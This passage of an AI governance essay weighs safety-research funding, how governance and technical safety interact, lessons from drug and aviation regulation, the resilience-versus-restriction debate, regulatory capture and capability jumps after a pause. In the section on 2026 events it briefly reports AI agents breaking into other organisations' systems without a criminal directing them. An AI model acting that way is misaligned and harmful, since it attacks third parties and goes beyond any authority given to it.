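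Governments can also fund research to develop the missing methods. A 1% levy on the revenue of five companies that each take in $30 billion a year would raise $1.5 billion annually, enough to employ 3,000 researchers at $500,000 each. Limits on development would give those researchers more time, but the extra time would be of little use unless the research was being done.

### Why governance and technical safety may multiply

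Suppose humanity avoids catastrophe only if researchers find a safety method that works and the leading developers all use it. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is then the chance that researchers find one times the chance that the developers all use it. The table shows what happens if better governance raises the chance of use from 50% to 70%.

| Chance that a method exists | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, weaker governance | Chance of avoiding catastrophe, better governance | Gain |
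|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 7% | 2 points |
| 50% | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| 90% | 45% | 63% | 18 points |

The same improvement in governance is worth nine times as much when technical safety is good as when it is poor. Improving both also gains more than the sum of improving each alone. If governance and technical safety each have a 50% chance of succeeding, raising either chance to 70% adds 10 percentage points to the chance that both succeed, while raising both to 70% adds 24.

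An impact score for governance means little without an assumption about how well the technical work is going. This is a problem for any list that ranks levers separately, including the AI Transition Model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a technical safety method exists and a 60% chance that developers would use it. Raising the first chance by ten percentage points through technical work would add six points to the chance of avoiding catastrophe, while raising the second by ten points through governance would add two. Governance would have to be three times as easy to shift to be an equally good investment. If the two starting chances were swapped, governance would have the same threefold advantage.

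The levers don't always multiply like this, and progress on one can make the other less valuable. In Carlsmith's calculation, catastrophe requires several steps, and governance and technical safety can each block a different one. If each alone would halve a 10% risk, together they would cut it to 2.5%, so the second would remove only 2.5 percentage points instead of five.

A pause in AI development can prevent catastrophe for as long as it holds, even without any safety method. Someone who is pessimistic about technical safety should therefore favour strict limits on development, while an optimist should favour rules that spread good methods to every developer. Both might give governance an impact score of 60 while supporting very different laws.

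### What regulation did for medicines and aircraft

Drug approval has prevented disasters. Around 1960, companies in dozens of countries sold thalidomide, often as a treatment for morning sickness, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. In the United States, Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration kept asking for better evidence and never approved the drug. The country had 17 known cases, some caused by samples that the manufacturer had given to doctors.

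Drug approval is also expensive and may reduce the number of new drugs. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that new drugs had fallen from about 42 a year before the 1962 law to 16 a year after it. He blamed the law for most of the fall, though critics noted that the decline had begun earlier. Wouters and colleagues (2020) put the median cost of developing a new drug at about $1 billion, including the cost of failures, but companies would have run some of the trials included in that figure anyway.

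Patients can also die while they wait for a drug to be approved. After 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) hire more reviewers and decide faster. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster decisions saved 140,000–310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn as unsafe. By this estimate, the FDA had been too slow before. A slow AI regulator could likewise delay cures that AI would have helped to find. But the case for waiting is stronger for the most dangerous AI, because a regulator can take a bad drug off the market, while nobody can recall a published model or reverse an extinction.

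Aviation safety has improved even more clearly. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, and his colleagues calculated that a passenger's risk of dying on a flight fell about 39-fold, from one in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Better engines and navigation account for much of the drop, but regulators required many of the improvements and made airlines report near misses.

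Certifying a new type of airliner takes five to nine years, and several generations of AI models would come out in that time. Aviation regulators also learned from hundreds of crashes, none of which was a global catastrophe. AI regulators will have to rely on near misses such as the break-in at Hugging Face. Medicines and aircraft are therefore good evidence that regulation can make a dangerous technology much safer over decades, but weaker evidence that it can prevent a catastrophe that has never happened before.

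### Resilience instead of restriction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think restrictions on AI development are misdirected. In 2025 they argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's benefits and risks come mostly from its use, and that people adopt new technology slowly. Factories saw little benefit from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned them around it. By August 2024, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

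In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from criminals. They propose to deal with misuse through resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They think AI has no equivalent bottleneck because competitors can match the best models within months. To keep dangerous abilities rare, governments would have to license models and then restrict open-weight ones. A single breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls, and a society that had relied on them would then be badly prepared.

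They would rather pay people to find software flaws, test the defences of hospitals and power grids, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. For years, automated tools that anyone could download have been far better than people at finding some software flaws. These tools have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

Critics reply that this argument assumes AI will stay within familiar limits. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will start improving itself in a loop within 2–10 years, and that the resulting models will make those limits irrelevant. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that even a slow transformation can be fundamentally different from earlier ones, so evidence of gradual adoption doesn't settle whether AI is a normal technology.

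Events in 2026 have mostly supported the critics. AI agents broke into other organisations' systems without a criminal directing them, and METR found signs that AI was speeding up AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and plan regular tests for self-improvement. They also accept that slowing the pace of change can provide valuable time. But in their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers written by AI agents. Most of the tests behind METR's estimate have easily checked answers, so AI could be improving rapidly on such tests while remaining poor at open-ended research.

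Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their best arguments dispute only the speed and scale of the change, and that none is conclusive. Governments therefore have to allow for the possibility that the critics are right.

Resilience and restriction also deal with partly different dangers. DNA screening makes it harder to build a known virus, whether a person or an AI system made the plan. It would do much less against a system that was better than people at finding ways round every defence. But resilience has a clear advantage against ordinary misuse, because open-weight models follow the frontier so closely that restrictions can delay criminals only by months.

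Kapoor and Narayanan think early government testing could help by giving defenders a head start, if officials do it well. They admit that resilience requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate, which the US government does badly, while a president can act alone to restrict companies. Resilience might therefore have a high impact but be harder to achieve than the restrictions they oppose.

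### Who gains power from the rules

When companies know more about a technology than their regulator does, they can end up shaping the rules. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, and US authorities then grounded the model for 20 months. Flying nevertheless remained extremely safe overall, so a regulator that has grown too close to an industry can still be much better than none.

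AI companies are already trying to write their own rules. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) describes a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, under which a judge could block a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Leaving the decision to a judge would protect companies from vindictive officials. But it is hard to prove that an unreleased model poses an imminent threat, which helps explain why Hashim thought the bill could make dangerous models harder to stop.

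Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill infuriated safety advocates, and the company promised changes (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). This is good evidence that companies seek favourable rules, but not that they always get them. Their motives can also be hard to judge. OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*), and it may have wanted safety, fewer competitors or both.

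Rules can favour large companies even when nobody intends it. A licence that costs $20 million a year in tests and lawyers would take less than 0.1% of revenue from a company with revenue of $30 billion, but 40% from one with revenue of $50 million. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that after the EU's privacy law took effect in 2018, websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers and the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, at least for some months. Lawmakers can reduce this effect by exempting small developers, as most frontier AI bills do.

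Power over AI would be concentrated even without regulation. In *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ali writes that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control roughly two thirds of the cloud computing market without any licensing law. He suggests treating them like the railways that once carried 90% of American coal, by making them serve competitors on fair terms and splitting them up if necessary. Chips are so expensive that there would probably be few frontier developers under any rules.

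The danger from the state is harder to fix, because the state would be enforcing the rules. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the US government put export controls on encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The courts and later administrations undid most of those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking. They see similar overreach in the government's decision to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A government that can switch off any company's model could use that power to help its friends or to keep the best models for itself. The Delphi panel also expected mitigations to reduce power centralisation less than the other leading risks.

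Opponents of state power therefore have a reason to want a careful statute, with published criteria and appeals to a court. Without one, the state may still impose improvised controls, as it did in June 2026.

### When a pause ends

A pause on training larger models could lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Suppose the compute used in the largest training runs normally grows fourfold each year, and developers keep buying chips during a one-year pause. When the pause ends, they could train a model with four times as much compute as the last one in a single step. If better algorithms had also cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds, the jump would be equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same point earlier, but through several smaller models, and they might have noticed a problem in any of them.

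No government has paused frontier AI, so evidence about what happens after a pause comes from other fields. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing and exploded more than 50 bombs in about two months, including the most powerful ever tested. It had used part of the break to prepare. By contrast, no obvious burst of experiments followed when the US government lifted its 2014–2017 pause on funding research that could make some viruses more dangerous. Neither case is very close to AI, but competing AI developers resemble the nuclear powers more than the virologists whose funding was paused.

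The jump would probably be smaller than the calculated twelvefold increase, because companies that couldn't train larger models would have less reason to buy chips and investors would have less reason to fund those purchases. Governments could also lift a pause gradually, for example by letting developers double their training compute every six months and requiring tests at each step. SAFE could use its power to limit the growth of capabilities in this way. The worst pause would be one that a new president suddenly revoked after a year in which companies had stockpiled chips and nobody had improved safety methods.
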